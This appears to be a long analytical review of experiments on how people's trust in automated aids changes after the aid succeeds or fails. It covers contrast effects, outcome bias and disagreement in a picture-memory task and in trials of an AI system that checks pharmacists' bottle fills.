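In the memory task, the aid's reliability made no significant difference to the adjustments in any of the comparisons, although one might expect a failure to do more damage when the aid rarely fails. Participants' general propensity to trust machines, measured by questionnaire at the start, made no significant difference either. Yang and colleagues therefore pooled the three groups for the tests described above.

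Reliability did predict trust after the last trial, which averaged 81.6 with the 90% reliable aid and 56.6 with the 70% reliable aid. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to accumulation, because a less reliable aid fails more often and its user suffers more of the same losses.

This explanation is probably right in outline, but it doesn't fully account for the figures. Replacing one success with one failure lowers trust by nearly 6 points, since the participant loses a little over 4 points and misses a gain of about 1.5. The 70% aid failed eight more times than the 90% aid, so if every adjustment were of average size, trust in the two aids would have ended about 45 points apart, but the actual gap was 25. The adjustments must therefore have differed between the groups or shrunk during the session, though the tests could not detect this with about 25 people in each group. The upper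 limit of the rating scale is one likely reason the adjustments varied.

### Patterns that participants made themselves

The performance patterns in Yang and colleagues' study depended on what participants remembered and whether they took the advice, so they were not randomly assigned. But each test compares participants with themselves, so a tendency for forgetful people to trust machines more can't explain the gap between 011 and 111.

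It could still come from the difficulty of the trials. People make more mistakes on hard pairs of pictures, so the trials in 011 were probably harder on average than those in 111. A participant who thinks "that was a difficult one, and the aid got it" will raise their trust without comparing the aid's answer with their own.

The memory task used two kinds of picture pair, both taken from a 1981 experiment by the psychologist Endel Tulving. In some pairs the new picture resembled the old one beside it, and in others it resembled a different picture from the earlier series, which can trick people into recognising the wrong one. Windsor and colleagues' students chose correctly 63% of the time with the first kind and 59% with the second, a difference small enough to be chance. The mixture of pairs therefore probably did not matter much, although some pictures are surely easier to remember than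 others.

Trust may itself affect which pattern occurs. *Adjust for Trust* hypothesises that people switch to the aid's answer more readily when they already trust it. If so, 011 and 100, which both require the participant to switch, would tend to occur when trust is already high.

This would bias the two contrast tests in opposite directions. Someone with high trust has less room to move up the slider after a success, so the 0.7-point gap would understate the real effect. They have more room to move down after a failure, so part of the 0.8-point gap could come from their higher starting level. The reported tests don't adjust for trust before each trial. Comparing only trials that began at similar levels of trust would show how much this matters, and the data for that comparison exist.

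The pharmacist experiment has a similar weakness, because whether the AI disagreed with a pharmacist depended on the pharmacist's initial decision. Kim and colleagues therefore treat their comparisons of agreement with disagreement as exploratory. The contrast tests in the memory task deserve the same caution, even though Yang and colleagues planned them in advance.

### Contrast or disagreement

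A more basic problem is that there are only two pictures to choose from, so the aid and the participant must have chosen different pictures if only the aid is right, and the same picture if both are wrong.

| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant right alone** | agree | disagree |
| **Participant wrong alone** | disagree | agree |

Write h for the participant's first answer and a for the aid's recommendation, each 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Disagreement is then

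D = |h − a|

D equals 1 − h when the aid is right (a = 1) and h when it is wrong (a = 0). In either case, whether the participant was right determines whether the participant and the aid disagreed.

Both contrast hypotheses can therefore be restated in terms of disagreement instead of contrast: when the aid disagreed with the participant, a success raises trust more and a failure lowers it more. The results fit this version as well as the original. Better statistics, a larger sample, or random assignment of right and wrong first answers would not distinguish the two versions, because both apply to the same trials. The story of Amy and Marina has the same ambiguity. The system did better than the doctor only on Marina, but Marina was also the only patient on whom they disagreed.

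Under the contrast explanation, participants compare how both answers turned out, then credit the aid for doing better than they did or blame it for doing worse. The disagreement explanation does not depend on this comparison. When the aid recommends the picture they didn't choose, participants have to look again and decide whose answer to keep. They may pay more attention to the aid on these trials and so react more strongly to the feedback.

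Trust rose more after 011, where the aid contradicted people, than after 111, where it agreed with them. This rules out one simple form of the disagreement explanation, that people merely dislike being contradicted, because trust would then have risen less after 011.

A third explanation is that participants judge the aid by how it affected their result. In 011, its advice turned a wrong answer into a right one, and in 100 it turned a right answer into a wrong one. In 111 and 000, the participant would have reached the same result without it. Judging the aid this way would produce both observed gaps.

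Pattern 010 is some evidence against this explanation. There the aid was right, but the participant ignored it and stayed wrong, so the advice did not help. Trust still rose by 1.6 points, compared with 1.2 in 111, where the participant ended up right. Yang and colleagues did not test this difference, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, people can give an aid extra credit for a correct answer that they failed to use. Both contrast and disagreement could explain that. A study could separate the two by offering more than two possible answers, so that the person and the aid can both be wrong and still disagree.

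### Self-confidence and trust

Yang and colleagues also draw a wider conclusion from the contrast tests about how trust in an aid relates to self-confidence. In 1994 Lee and Moray proposed that operators use an automatic controller when they trust it more than they trust themselves, and take over by hand when their self-confidence is higher. On this view, trust and self-confidence are separate quantities that a person compares.

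Some researchers measure this comparison as the difference between a person's ratings of trust in the aid and of self-confidence. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* uses this measure for people who matched photographs of faces with help from a recognition system that was 95% accurate. People with higher trust relative to their self-confidence tended to improve more with the system's help (a correlation of 0.32).

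Yang and colleagues object to treating self-confidence and trust as independent, meaning unassociated. They argue that the two are probably linked, because the contrast tests show an association between people's ability to do the task alone and how they adjust their trust, and ability is closely related to self-confidence.

For the second step they cite *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017), a review of research on police line-ups. It finds that confident witnesses are usually right when the line-up is fair, nobody influences the witness, and the witness states their confidence immediately, at the first test of memory. When the line-up is unfair, even a very confident identification may be wrong.

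In the picture test, the link between confidence and accuracy is much weaker. Windsor and colleagues asked students to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each choice. The ratings averaged 50 for correct choices and 41 for incorrect ones. Whether a choice was correct accounted for only about 2% of the variation in confidence, while the feeling of remembering the picture accounted for about 33%. Students who did better overall were not significantly more confident. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy only near the top of the scale, where choices rated 76 or more were right 78% of the time, compared with 57 to 61% at lower levels.

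Whether someone's first answer was right is thus a poor guide to how confident they felt when they gave it. Participants in the aided memory task also rated their confidence before they saw the recommendation, and they found out whether they had been right only after their final choice. The contrast tests therefore relate trust to a success or failure that participants discovered afterwards. That outcome comes from a single trial, whereas self-confidence, as Lee and Moray use the term, is an operator's belief about how well they can run the plant by hand.

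Studies that measure both attitudes directly have mixed results. In *Assessing the relationship between subjective trust, confidence measurements, and mouse trajectory characteristics* (2023), participants rated both their trust and their confidence after each trial. People with higher average trust also tended to have higher average confidence, with a correlation of 0.20. This is evidence against strict independence, but the correlation is weak and in the opposite direction from what a contrast effect would suggest. If people trust an aid less the better they do without it, more confident people should trust it less. Some of the correlation may also come from people who give high ratings on every scale.

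Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested the idea that people weigh their trust in an aid against their confidence in themselves. Eighty students judged from the length of bars whether a product was faulty, first alone and then with one of two alarm systems. The better system's signals were right 90% of the time and the worse one's 70%. The researchers adjusted the bars so that the students' own ability would fall between the two. The students rated their confidence and their trust on matching five-point scales.

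Students who trusted the system more relied on it more and performed better with it, but their self-confidence was related to neither. Their self-confidence was about as high as their trust in the better system, although that system was more accurate than they were. They also used the worse system when they would have done better without it. Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that people may not be comparing their trust with their self-confidence at all, and suggest that they instead divide the work as they would in a team. If so, the correlation in the face-matching study may come entirely from the trust half of the score.

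None of these studies shows how confidence and trust interact from one trial to the next, but data from the memory experiment could. Yang and colleagues collected a confidence rating with every first answer but did not use the ratings in their reported tests. They could use them to test whether trust rises more when the aid corrects a confident answer or a guess. A confident participant has more reason to be surprised by the correction, and a wrong guess does not make the aid look good by comparison.

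## Comparing a right final answer with a wrong one

In their contrast tests, Yang and colleagues compared trials that ended the same way but differed in whether the person's first answer was right. They also compared trials that began the same way and ended differently. Suppose the person picks the wrong picture and the aid recommends the right one. The person may switch and end up right (011), or refuse and end up wrong (010). The aid did equally well both times. If trust rises less when the final answer is wrong, that is an example of what researchers call outcome bias, which means rating the same decision or advice as worse because it happened to end badly.

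Yang and colleagues use "contrast effect" only for the comparison between the system and what the person could do alone. They treat the comparison between a good result and a bad one separately, as outcome bias, because the two effects can favour more trust after different cases. Take Amy and Marina, the invented patients whose skin cancer the decision system correctly identified. The doctor had also recognised Amy's cancer but had missed Marina's. If Marina's treatment works and Amy's fails, both effects favour more trust in the system after Marina's case. If the results are reversed, the contrast effect still favours more trust after Marina's case, because the system did better than the doctor, but outcome bias favours more trust after Amy's.

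### Judging a decision by its result

Baron and Hershey (1988) ran the classic experiments on outcome bias, reported in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. They accepted that results are often good evidence about a decision. If a patient dies, someone who doesn't know what the surgeon knew can reasonably suspect that the risk was high. People also learn the odds for next time from results, as when a player draws cards from a deck without knowing what is in it. Baron and Hershey therefore told participants everything the decision-maker had known, including the probabilities, so that the result gave them no further evidence about the quality of the decision.

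One of their cases concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. Students rated this decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

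| Experiment | Participants | What they rated | Scale | Average advantage of a good result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | medical decisions | −3 to 3 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 41 | medical decisions | −30 to 30 | 3.5 to 5.0, depending on the type of case |
| 3 | 40 | choices between gambles | −30 to 30 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 29 | medical decisions | −30 to 30 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 25 of the same 29 | the physician's future competence | 0 to 100 | 3.4 |

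In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, each student saw both versions of every case, spaced apart. The students rated the version with the good result higher in 44% of pairs and lower in 9%. They gave equal ratings in the rest, often because they remembered their earlier answer. When Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether results should count, seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias.

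In the fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey specified that the physician who made the decision never performed the operation, so that students could not take a patient's death as a sign of that physician's poor surgical skill. They also left out the ratings of students who thought results should count. The bias became small but did not disappear.

The fifth experiment comes closest to measuring reliance. Each of 111 students imagined that a classmate would choose a deck of cards for both of them, and that they would each win $20 if the card drawn was red. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other was a mystery deck. After two such choices, the students could let the classmate decide again or take over, and they said how much they would pay, or want to be paid, to let the classmate decide.

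In one version, the classmate chose the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. When both draws won, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate decide and 1 became less willing. When both draws lost, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. Yet the losing classmate had chosen better, because drawing a black card from the mystery deck was a reason to leave it. The winning classmate left after drawing a red card, which was a reason to stay.

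These experiments were small, but later work supports their findings. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports a replication of the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure (d = 1.10). When the patient had made the decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90 (d = 0.77). The effects may be larger than in 1988 because participants had no earlier answer to remember, or because the replication used only this one case.

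The replication differs from the original on whether people regard the effect as a mistake. Only 44 participants said that results should probably or definitely not count. Those 44 still rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96), but most of the others were judging it as they thought they should. Neither study included a group who rated the decision without knowing its result, just as many contrast experiments have no group who judge the target alone.

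Outcome bias also affects trust. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2021 study by König-Kersting and others in which the results of risky investments changed people's trust in a financial agent, even though chance alone determined those results. Automated aids differ from this case because the user usually helps produce the result.

### The two tests in the memory experiment

Yang and colleagues predicted outcome bias after both good and bad advice, but found reliable evidence of it only after bad advice.

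When the person's first answer was wrong and the aid was right, trust rose by 1.9 points if the final answer was right (011) and by 1.6 if it was wrong (010). This difference could easily be due to chance (p = .29). When the person's first answer was right and the aid was wrong, trust fell by 3.7 points if the final answer was right (101) and by 5.0 if it was wrong (100). This difference is statistically reliable but fairly small (p = .01, d = 0.36). Yang and colleagues conclude that people partly forgive an aid's error if it does no harm. They find this disconcerting because the aid influences the result without fully determining it.

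The null result after good advice is weak evidence that the final answer makes no difference. Judging from the reported test statistics, the true gap could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9 points after good advice, and from about 0.3 to 2.3 points after bad advice. These ranges overlap, and Yang and colleagues did not test whether one gap was larger than the other. If the gap after good advice is as small as it appears (d of about 0.13), an experiment would need more than 400 participants to have a good chance of detecting it.

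In two comparisons that were not tested statistically, outcome bias and the contrast effect predict opposite orders, as in the second version of Amy's and Marina's story. After good advice, the average was higher in 010 (+1.6) than in 111 (+1.2), as the contrast effect predicts. After bad advice, the average was lower in 000 (−4.2) than in 101 (−3.7), as outcome bias predicts. Both differences may be noise, but they fit the planned tests, in which the contrast effect was clear only after good advice and outcome bias was clear only after bad advice.

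### Self-serving bias as an explanation

Yang and colleagues suggest that the effect of the final answer after good advice was hidden by self-serving bias, the tendency of people to credit their successes to their own qualities and blame their failures on circumstances. In 011 the aid deserves most of the credit for the right final answer, while in 010 the person's mistake is mostly to blame for the wrong one. To protect their self-esteem, people may appreciate the aid less in 011 than they should. Trust would then rise too little in 011, and the gap in trust between 011 and 010 would shrink.

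The account of who caused what is roughly right, but it leaves out the person's decision whether to accept the advice. The person sensibly accepted it in 011 and rejected it in 010. Someone who takes some credit for accepting good advice is therefore not necessarily flattering themselves.

People do show self-serving bias in some tasks that mix their own contribution with something else. *Blaming Luck, Claiming Skill* reports an experiment in which rewards depended on either skill or chance, and participants credited their successes to their own ability and blamed their failures on randomness. *What to Blame?* (Coutts, Gerhards and Murad, 2024) found biased learning when feedback combined a person's own ability with a teammate's, but the bias disappeared when a random factor replaced the teammate. An automated aid has its own ability, like a teammate, but is not a person, so it isn't obvious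 which result should apply to it.

Coutts and colleagues argue that people can distort their judgments more easily when they are uncertain about several causes at once. Participants in the memory task had little room to do this because they could work out exactly whose answer was right, though they could still misjudge how much credit the aid deserved.

Users can't always trace a result in this way. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had 26 people command aircraft in a naval game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Players divided their aircraft between the two tasks every minute, for up to seven minutes, and saw a final score when the game ended. They changed their strategy more after bad games than after good ones, often in ways that had little to do with what had gone wrong, and tended to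 blame one of the advisers. Parakh and Feigh also cite an earlier finding that people tend to share the credit for good results but blame a single party for bad ones. That party is sometimes the human and sometimes the AI, whereas a self-serving bias should have led people to blame the AI consistently.

Even if participants were biased, the bias may not have hidden an outcome effect. A person who protects their self-esteem in 011 by giving the aid too little credit should also protect it in 010 by blaming the aid for the wrong final answer, perhaps because its advice looked unconvincing. That would hold trust down in 010 as well, so the gap in trust between the two patterns could stay the same or even widen. Yang and colleagues apply the bias only to 011.

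The contrast test also fits this explanation poorly. Of the three patterns with good advice, 011 raised trust the most, and reliably more than 111, in which the person had needed no help. If accepting help hurt people's self-esteem and they trusted the aid less as a result, we would expect a smaller rise. The rise might have been even larger without the bias, but the data don't show how large it should have been. An experimenter could check by asking participants after each trial how much of the result they owed to the aid.

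### The final answer also records reliance

A simpler problem is that participants chose their own final answers, whereas the patients in Baron and Hershey's cases lived or died by chance after the same decision. In all four of the patterns that Yang and colleagues used to test for outcome bias in the memory task, the aid and the person disagreed, so whether the final answer was right depended on whether the person followed the aid.

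*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI (2025)* has names for these four cases, which classify them by reliance:

| Pattern | Aid's advice | What the person did | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 011 | right | followed it | correct AI reliance |
| 010 | right | kept own answer | incorrect self-reliance |
| 101 | wrong | kept own answer | correct self-reliance |
| 100 | wrong | followed it | over-reliance |

Comparing 010 with 011 therefore means comparing people who rejected good advice with people who accepted it. The two groups may differ in their state of mind as well as in their results. Someone who keeps a wrong answer may have felt sure of it, and so be more surprised to learn that the aid was right, which may raise their trust more. This could offset any negative effect of the wrong result on trust and produce the small gap that Yang and colleagues found.

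Trust before the trial may matter here as it does in the contrast tests. If trust tends to start higher on the slider in 011 and 100 than in 010 and 101, the gap after good advice would shrink and the gap after bad advice would grow. This difference in starting trust alone could make outcome bias seem to occur only after bad advice.

Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, reanalysed two experiments in which a simulated robot scouted buildings and advised people whether to put on protective gear. The robot's right and wrong recommendations followed a script, so users of the same version got different results only because they made different choices. Users who made more correct choices rated the robot as more benevolent afterwards. Each extra correct choice was associated with a rating about 0.13 points higher on a seven-point scale in the first experiment,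 where users made 24 choices, and 0.10 points higher in the second, where they made 45. The results for ratings of the robot's ability were weak, and those for its integrity appeared only in the first experiment.

Gurney and colleagues think that users let their feelings about their own performance colour their view of the robot. But a user can make two kinds of mistake, following bad advice and ignoring good advice, and the published figures allow a rough separation of the two. The statistical model for the second experiment gives benevolence a weight of 4.5 on the share of correct choices and −5.2 on the share of recommendations followed. Following one piece of bad advice means one correct choice fewer and one recommendation followed more. Ignoring one piece of good advice means one fewer of each. Over 45 choices, the change in the benevolence rating is therefore:

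bad advice followed: (−4.5 − 5.2) / 45 ≈ −0.22

good advice ignored: (−4.5 + 5.2) / 45 ≈ +0.02

On these estimates, users held bad advice against the robot when they had acted on it, and hardly blamed the robot for good advice they had ignored. The weights for ability show the same pattern (−0.13 and about zero). In the first experiment, the difference was smaller (−0.17 and −0.08 for benevolence) and could be chance. The comparison is between people, so attentive users may have been both better at spotting bad advice and more inclined to like the robot. Still, the results of the second experiment match those of the memory task, where the final answer clearly mattered only after bad advice.

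### What happened and what would have happened

This pattern may arise partly because people compare the result with what would have happened if they had chosen differently. In *Norm Theory*, Kahneman and Miller (1986) proposed that people judge how normal an event is by comparing it with alternatives they recall or imagine afterwards. A driver who has an accident on an unfamiliar route can easily imagine having taken the usual one, and so may regret the choice more. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) reports a replication of this effect with 684 participants, in which regret was stronger after unusual behaviour than after routine behaviour.

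Baron and Hershey's third experiment showed that what a rejected option would have paid affects how people rate a decision. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, and he took the $200. Although he received $200 either way, participants rated his choice at 15.1 when they learned that the gamble would have paid nothing and at 9.3 when they learned that it would have paid $300.

Mellers, Schwartz and colleagues (1997), in *Decision Affect Theory*, put the idea into a formula. When a gamble can end in a or b and ends in a, the person's feeling about it is

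feeling(a) = α + β × [u(a) + g(u(a) − u(b)) × (1 − s(a))]

Here u(a) is the value of what happened and u(b) the value of what might have happened instead. The function g turns the difference between them into elation or disappointment. The term s(a) is how likely the person thought a was, and a surprising result has a stronger effect. The numbers α and β only convert the feeling to a rating scale.

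Mellers and colleagues tested the formula on students who watched a pointer spin on a pie chart and rated their feelings from −50 to 50. Students rated a $56.70 win at 36 when it had been 94% likely and at 46 when it had been 9% likely. With even odds, they rated an $8 win at 26 when the alternative was losing $32, but at 0 when the alternative was winning $32. Disappointment was also stronger than elation. The formula explained more than 99% of the variation in average ratings, though it had 20 adjustable numbers to fit 100 averages in one experiment and 156 in the other.

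The formula can be applied to a disagreement with an aid. Suppose the person is right 60% of the time alone, the aid is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they choose different pictures, the chance that the aid is right is

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73

Let a right answer be worth 1 and a wrong one 0, let g leave the difference unchanged, and ignore α and β. If the person judges the odds correctly, the formula gives these feelings:

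| Pattern | What the person did | Chance of that result | Predicted feeling | Observed trust adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 011 | accepted good advice | 0.73 | 1 + 0.27 = 1.27 | +1.9 |
| 010 | ignored good advice | 0.73 | 0 − 0.27 = −0.27 | +1.6 |
| 101 | resisted bad advice | 0.27 | 1 + 0.73 = 1.73 | −3.7 |
| 100 | gave in to bad advice | 0.27 | 0 − 0.73 = −0.73 | −5.0 |

A person who ignored good advice took a risk and could have expected to be wrong, so the disappointment is mild. Someone who gave in to bad advice is more disappointed, having made the safer choice. Feelings about a right and a wrong final answer differ by about 1.5 after good advice and 2.5 after bad advice. If these feelings partly affect the trust rating, the final answer should make more difference to trust after bad advice, as it seemed to in the memory task.

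A person's feelings can be only a small part of trust, because resisting bad advice feels best of all and yet trust falls. The person also has to connect the feeling with the aid, which depends on the alternative they imagine. Someone who ignored good advice thinks "I should have listened", blaming themselves and favouring the aid. This should raise trust and counteract the bad mood, so the wrong final answer may lower trust little or not at all. Trust should fall furthest when someone gave in to bad advice and thinks "I would have been right without it", because both the disappointment and the imagined alternative count against the aid. Giving up one's own answer may also feel less normal than keeping it, which would make the regret stronger.

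This explanation covers both results without assuming that people protect their self-esteem, but it was easy to fit to them afterwards. If trust had risen much less in 010 than in 011, one could have said that the bad mood had the stronger effect. Mellers and colleagues also studied gambles in which participants made no choice they could regret, and measured feelings rather than trust.

An experimenter could separate the effect of the result from the effect of reliance by having the computer choose at random whether to submit the person's first answer or the aid's. The final answer would then not depend on how much the person trusted the aid or how sure they felt. If trust still fell more when the computer had submitted the aid's wrong answer, the result itself would be the cause. Participants could still think they would have been right without the aid, but they couldn't regret ignoring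 it, because they didn't choose which answer to submit.

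## When the aid contradicts the person and when it agrees

Yang and colleagues' two-picture memory task could not separate a contrast effect from a reaction to disagreement. A task with more options can separate them, because the person and the aid may both be wrong but choose different answers.

| First answer | Aid | Two options | Three or more options |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | agree | agree |
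| right | wrong | disagree | disagree |
| wrong | right | disagree | disagree |
| wrong | wrong | agree | agree or disagree |

If there are k options, and wrong answers are spread evenly and independently over the k − 1 wrong ones, two wrong answers match with probability 1 / (k − 1). That probability is 1 with two options and 1/4 with five.

The last row of the table allows two new comparisons. When the person and the aid are both wrong, an experimenter can measure the effect of disagreement alone by comparing trials on which they agree with trials on which they disagree. When the aid is wrong and disagrees with the person, the experimenter can measure the contrast effect with disagreement held constant by comparing people who were right with people who were wrong.

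Experimenters can also vary whether the advice appears before the person decides, when there is no decision to contradict, or only after the person makes a decision that the aid disagrees with. Comparing the same error under the two arrangements gives some idea of how much the contradiction itself matters, although in a yes-or-no task the person is always right when the aid wrongly disagrees.

### Incorrect reassurance

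Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*, used a task with five options. They introduce it with a hypothetical pharmacist, Sarah, who should fill a bottle with medication X but fills it with Z by mistake. A recognition system scans the bottle and misidentifies the pills. If it identifies them as Y, it raises an alarm, because the prescription is not for Y. If it identifies them as X, it gives a green light, and Sarah has no reason to look again. Kim and colleagues call the second case incorrect reassurance, an aid failure that confirms a wrong answer the person has already given.

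Their 35 participants, all students, each completed 60 mental-rotation trials. On each trial they saw a picture of a three-dimensional object and had 15 seconds to find the same object, turned to another angle, among five pictures. Two of the wrong pictures were mirror images and two showed other objects. The students chose a picture and rated their confidence, and the aid then displayed the object it had "recognised" in that picture. Finally, the students clicked "I was right" or "I was wrong", saw the correct answer and rated their trust.

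The aid recognised the chosen object correctly on 70% of trials and incorrectly on 20%. On the other 10% it displayed the reference object whatever the student had chosen, which was accurate if the student had chosen correctly and falsely reassuring if not.

| Aid's mistake after a wrong first answer | Mean trust adjustment | Right final answers | Time to give the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
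| displayed some other object | −0.8 | 63% | 4.8 seconds |
| displayed the reference object (incorrect reassurance) | −7.0 | 24% | 3.3 seconds |

A right final answer here meant clicking "I was wrong". After incorrect reassurance most students didn't, and they decided faster.

Kim and colleagues report a trust difference of 8.98 points, but their two means differ by only 6.2. The smaller figure is probably right, because with the reported means and standard deviations it gives an F of about 8.5, close to the published 8.57. On those figures, the true difference could be anywhere from about 2 to 10 points. Each student's average also rests on very few ratings, because only about six trials per student could produce incorrect reassurance, and only when the student's first answer was wrong. A student who was wrong on a third of those trials would have met it twice, and four students never met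 it.

The two failures also differed in usefulness, so they don't clearly show that an aid's failure does more damage when the aid agrees with the person. When the aid displayed some other object, it correctly implied that the student's choice did not match the reference. The aid had identified the wrong object but was right about whether the student should stand by the choice. This hardly counts as a failure if failure means a wrong recommendation, as it did in the memory task. A loss of only 0.8 points makes sense if students weighed the wrong identification against the useful warning.

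The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of disagreement. But it is evidence against the idea that contradiction makes every mistake more damaging, because students lost less trust after the mistake that contradicted them.

The contrast comparison has the same flaw. According to the abstract of *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*, the second-largest loss of trust followed trials on which the student was right and the aid misidentified the chosen object. That loss was larger than when the student was wrong and the aid displayed some other object, although the aid was wrong and disagreed with the student in both cases. A contrast effect would produce this order, but so would the fact that the aid's implied verdict, "no match", was false when the student was right and true when the student was wrong.

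Kim and colleagues attribute the extra loss after incorrect reassurance to outcome bias, since more of those trials ended in a wrong final answer. The abstract adds that trust suffered more in every pattern when the final answer was wrong. The final answer can hardly explain the whole difference, though. Wrong final answers were 38.5 percentage points more common after incorrect reassurance, so to produce a gap of 6.2 points, a wrong final answer would have to cost

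6.2 / 0.385 ≈ 16 points

more trust than a right one. In the memory task, the corresponding cost after bad advice was 1.3 points.

The students' confidence before they saw the aid's output may also have contributed. They rated it at 52 on the trials that ended in incorrect reassurance and at 43 on the others. The difference was not significant (p = .07), but students who felt surer of a wrong answer might have stuck to it whatever the aid displayed.

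*Beyond Binary Decisions* (Kim, Lester and Yang, 2025), a journal article by three of the four researchers, again examines how error type affects trust and performance. The 2026 pharmacist paper cites it as evidence for negativity bias and as one of the studies that used simplified tasks and non-expert participants. The pharmacist trials were partly meant to test whether the same patterns hold for professionals doing tasks close to their own work.

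### A pop-up that appears only on disagreement

In the 2026 trial, Kim and colleagues had 50 pharmacists each check 100 filled bottles without help and two blocks of 100 with an AI system. In one block, the screen showed the AI's assessment from the start, as a row of green or red boxes for the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line. In the other, the pharmacist first accepted or rejected the bottle, and the AI appeared only if it disagreed, with a prompt to confirm or change the decision. If it agreed, nothing appeared until the feedback.

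The clearest result is that the AI lost more trust for wrongly rejecting a correctly filled bottle when this contradicted the pharmacist. Trust fell by 18.1 points when the pharmacist had accepted the bottle, and by 10.8 points when the pharmacist had also wrongly rejected it, so that no pop-up appeared (p = .009 for the difference).

The published numbers of ratings don't fit the study's design. Each pharmacist saw 16 correct fills per block that the AI wrongly rejected, so 50 pharmacists should have given about 800 ratings of this error. For the pop-up block, the paper lists 90 of these ratings and 798 ratings of misfills that the AI wrongly approved, although each pharmacist saw at most five misfills that the AI had misidentified. The two sets of counts were almost certainly swapped. The means and standard deviations for the pop-up trials reproduce the overall spread reported for those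 trials only if the counts are switched back.

An earlier trial by the same research group helps explain why only 90 ratings remain for approved misfills, when five per pharmacist would give 250. That trial, reported in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), also used five misfills that the AI misidentified. The AI mistook three of them for a third drug, as in Sarah's case of medication Y, so it correctly advised rejecting them. It gave bad advice only on the other two, and two per pharmacist would give about 100 ratings.

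The following table shows the simple averages for the pop-up block, with the counts exchanged. One differs slightly from the model's estimate of −10.8.

| AI's error | AI contradicted a correct decision | AI agreed with a wrong decision, no pop-up |
|---|---|---|
| rejected a correct fill | −18.1 (769 ratings) | −11.1 (29 ratings) |
| approved a misfill | −9.0 (68 ratings) | −11.5 (22 ratings) |

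The exchanged counts are also consistent with pharmacists' unaided error rates. In Lester and colleagues' trial, pharmacists without help wrongly rejected about 5% of correct fills and wrongly accepted about 19% of misfills. On the exchanged counts, the first decisions in the table were wrong for about 4% of correct fills and 24% of misfills.

So the figure for a shared wrong rejection comes from 29 ratings with a standard deviation of 26 points. A standard model of the kind Kim and colleagues fitted assumes that ratings vary equally in all conditions, but they varied two or three times as much after AI errors as after correct predictions. A rough calculation that allows for the unequal variation puts the true difference between about −3 and 17 points. This evidence makes it plausible that pharmacists forgive an error they have shared, but it is weaker than the p-value of .009 suggests.

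The second row of the table does not support it. When the AI approved a misfill, trust fell slightly more if the pharmacist had made the same mistake. This case is the closest in the trial to incorrect reassurance, because a wrong medicine passes and nothing prompts a second look. The 2.5-point difference was not significant, and it was in the same direction as the student result.

Kim and colleagues put more weight on another comparison, in which trust changed by an average of 15.4 points when the pop-up appeared and 2.6 when it didn't. They suggest that an interruption that challenges the pharmacist strongly influences trust, but the comparison mainly shows that errors change trust more than correct predictions do. The AI was wrong on 81% of the trials with a pop-up and just over 1% of those without one, because pharmacists are usually right and so mostly disagree with the AI when it is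 mistaken.

The pharmacists' trust ratings after the AI was right can be used to check the success half of the contrast effect. Trust rose by 2.8 points after the AI caught a misfill that a pharmacist had accepted, compared with 1.6 when both had rejected it, which is the same order as in the memory task. But trust rose by only 0.1 points after the AI corrected a pharmacist who had rejected a good bottle, compared with 1.9 when both had accepted it. Neither difference was significant. Perhaps pharmacists are grateful for a correction that prevents harm but indifferent to one that saves a recount, though the data are too noisy to establish this.

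### Advice before or after the person's own decision

Comparing the two AI blocks as wholes avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on what the pharmacists decided. Every pharmacist completed both blocks, and Kim and colleagues balanced the order of the blocks. After the AI wrongly rejected a correct fill, trust fell by 17.8 points in the pop-up block and by 16.0 in the block where the AI's assessment was visible from the start. The 1.9-point difference is statistically significant (p = .008) but small (d = 0.13). For the other combinations of fill and prediction, the timing of the AI's assessment made no significant difference.

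Pharmacists accept nearly all correct fills without help, so in both blocks most of them were probably judging an AI that objected to a bottle they could see was correctly filled. The main difference was that the AI objected before they decided in one block and interrupted them with its objection afterwards in the other. Trust fell by 16 points even without the interruption, so most of the loss must come from something the two blocks had in common. The small remainder can't be divided between disagreement and interruption because, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, a pop-up combines the two.

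Studies of performance have had mixed results on whether advice should come before or after a person's own judgment. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment by Yin and others in which physicians who got advice after making their own diagnosis thought harder about it and diagnosed more accurately. In another, by Fogliato and others, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the AI's findings first. Those who had to commit to an answer first rarely changed it afterwards and rated the AI as less useful.

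In those clinical tasks, people may eventually learn whether they or the aid was right. In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, Wang, Ni and colleagues asked 59 trainee teachers to predict pupils' final grades without ever telling them the true grades. The trainees based each prediction on eight facts, such as earlier grades, absences and weekly study time. Half saw an AI's prediction before making their own, and half saw it afterwards. After each of the 25 trials, they rated their trust in the AI's recommendation on a seven-point scale.

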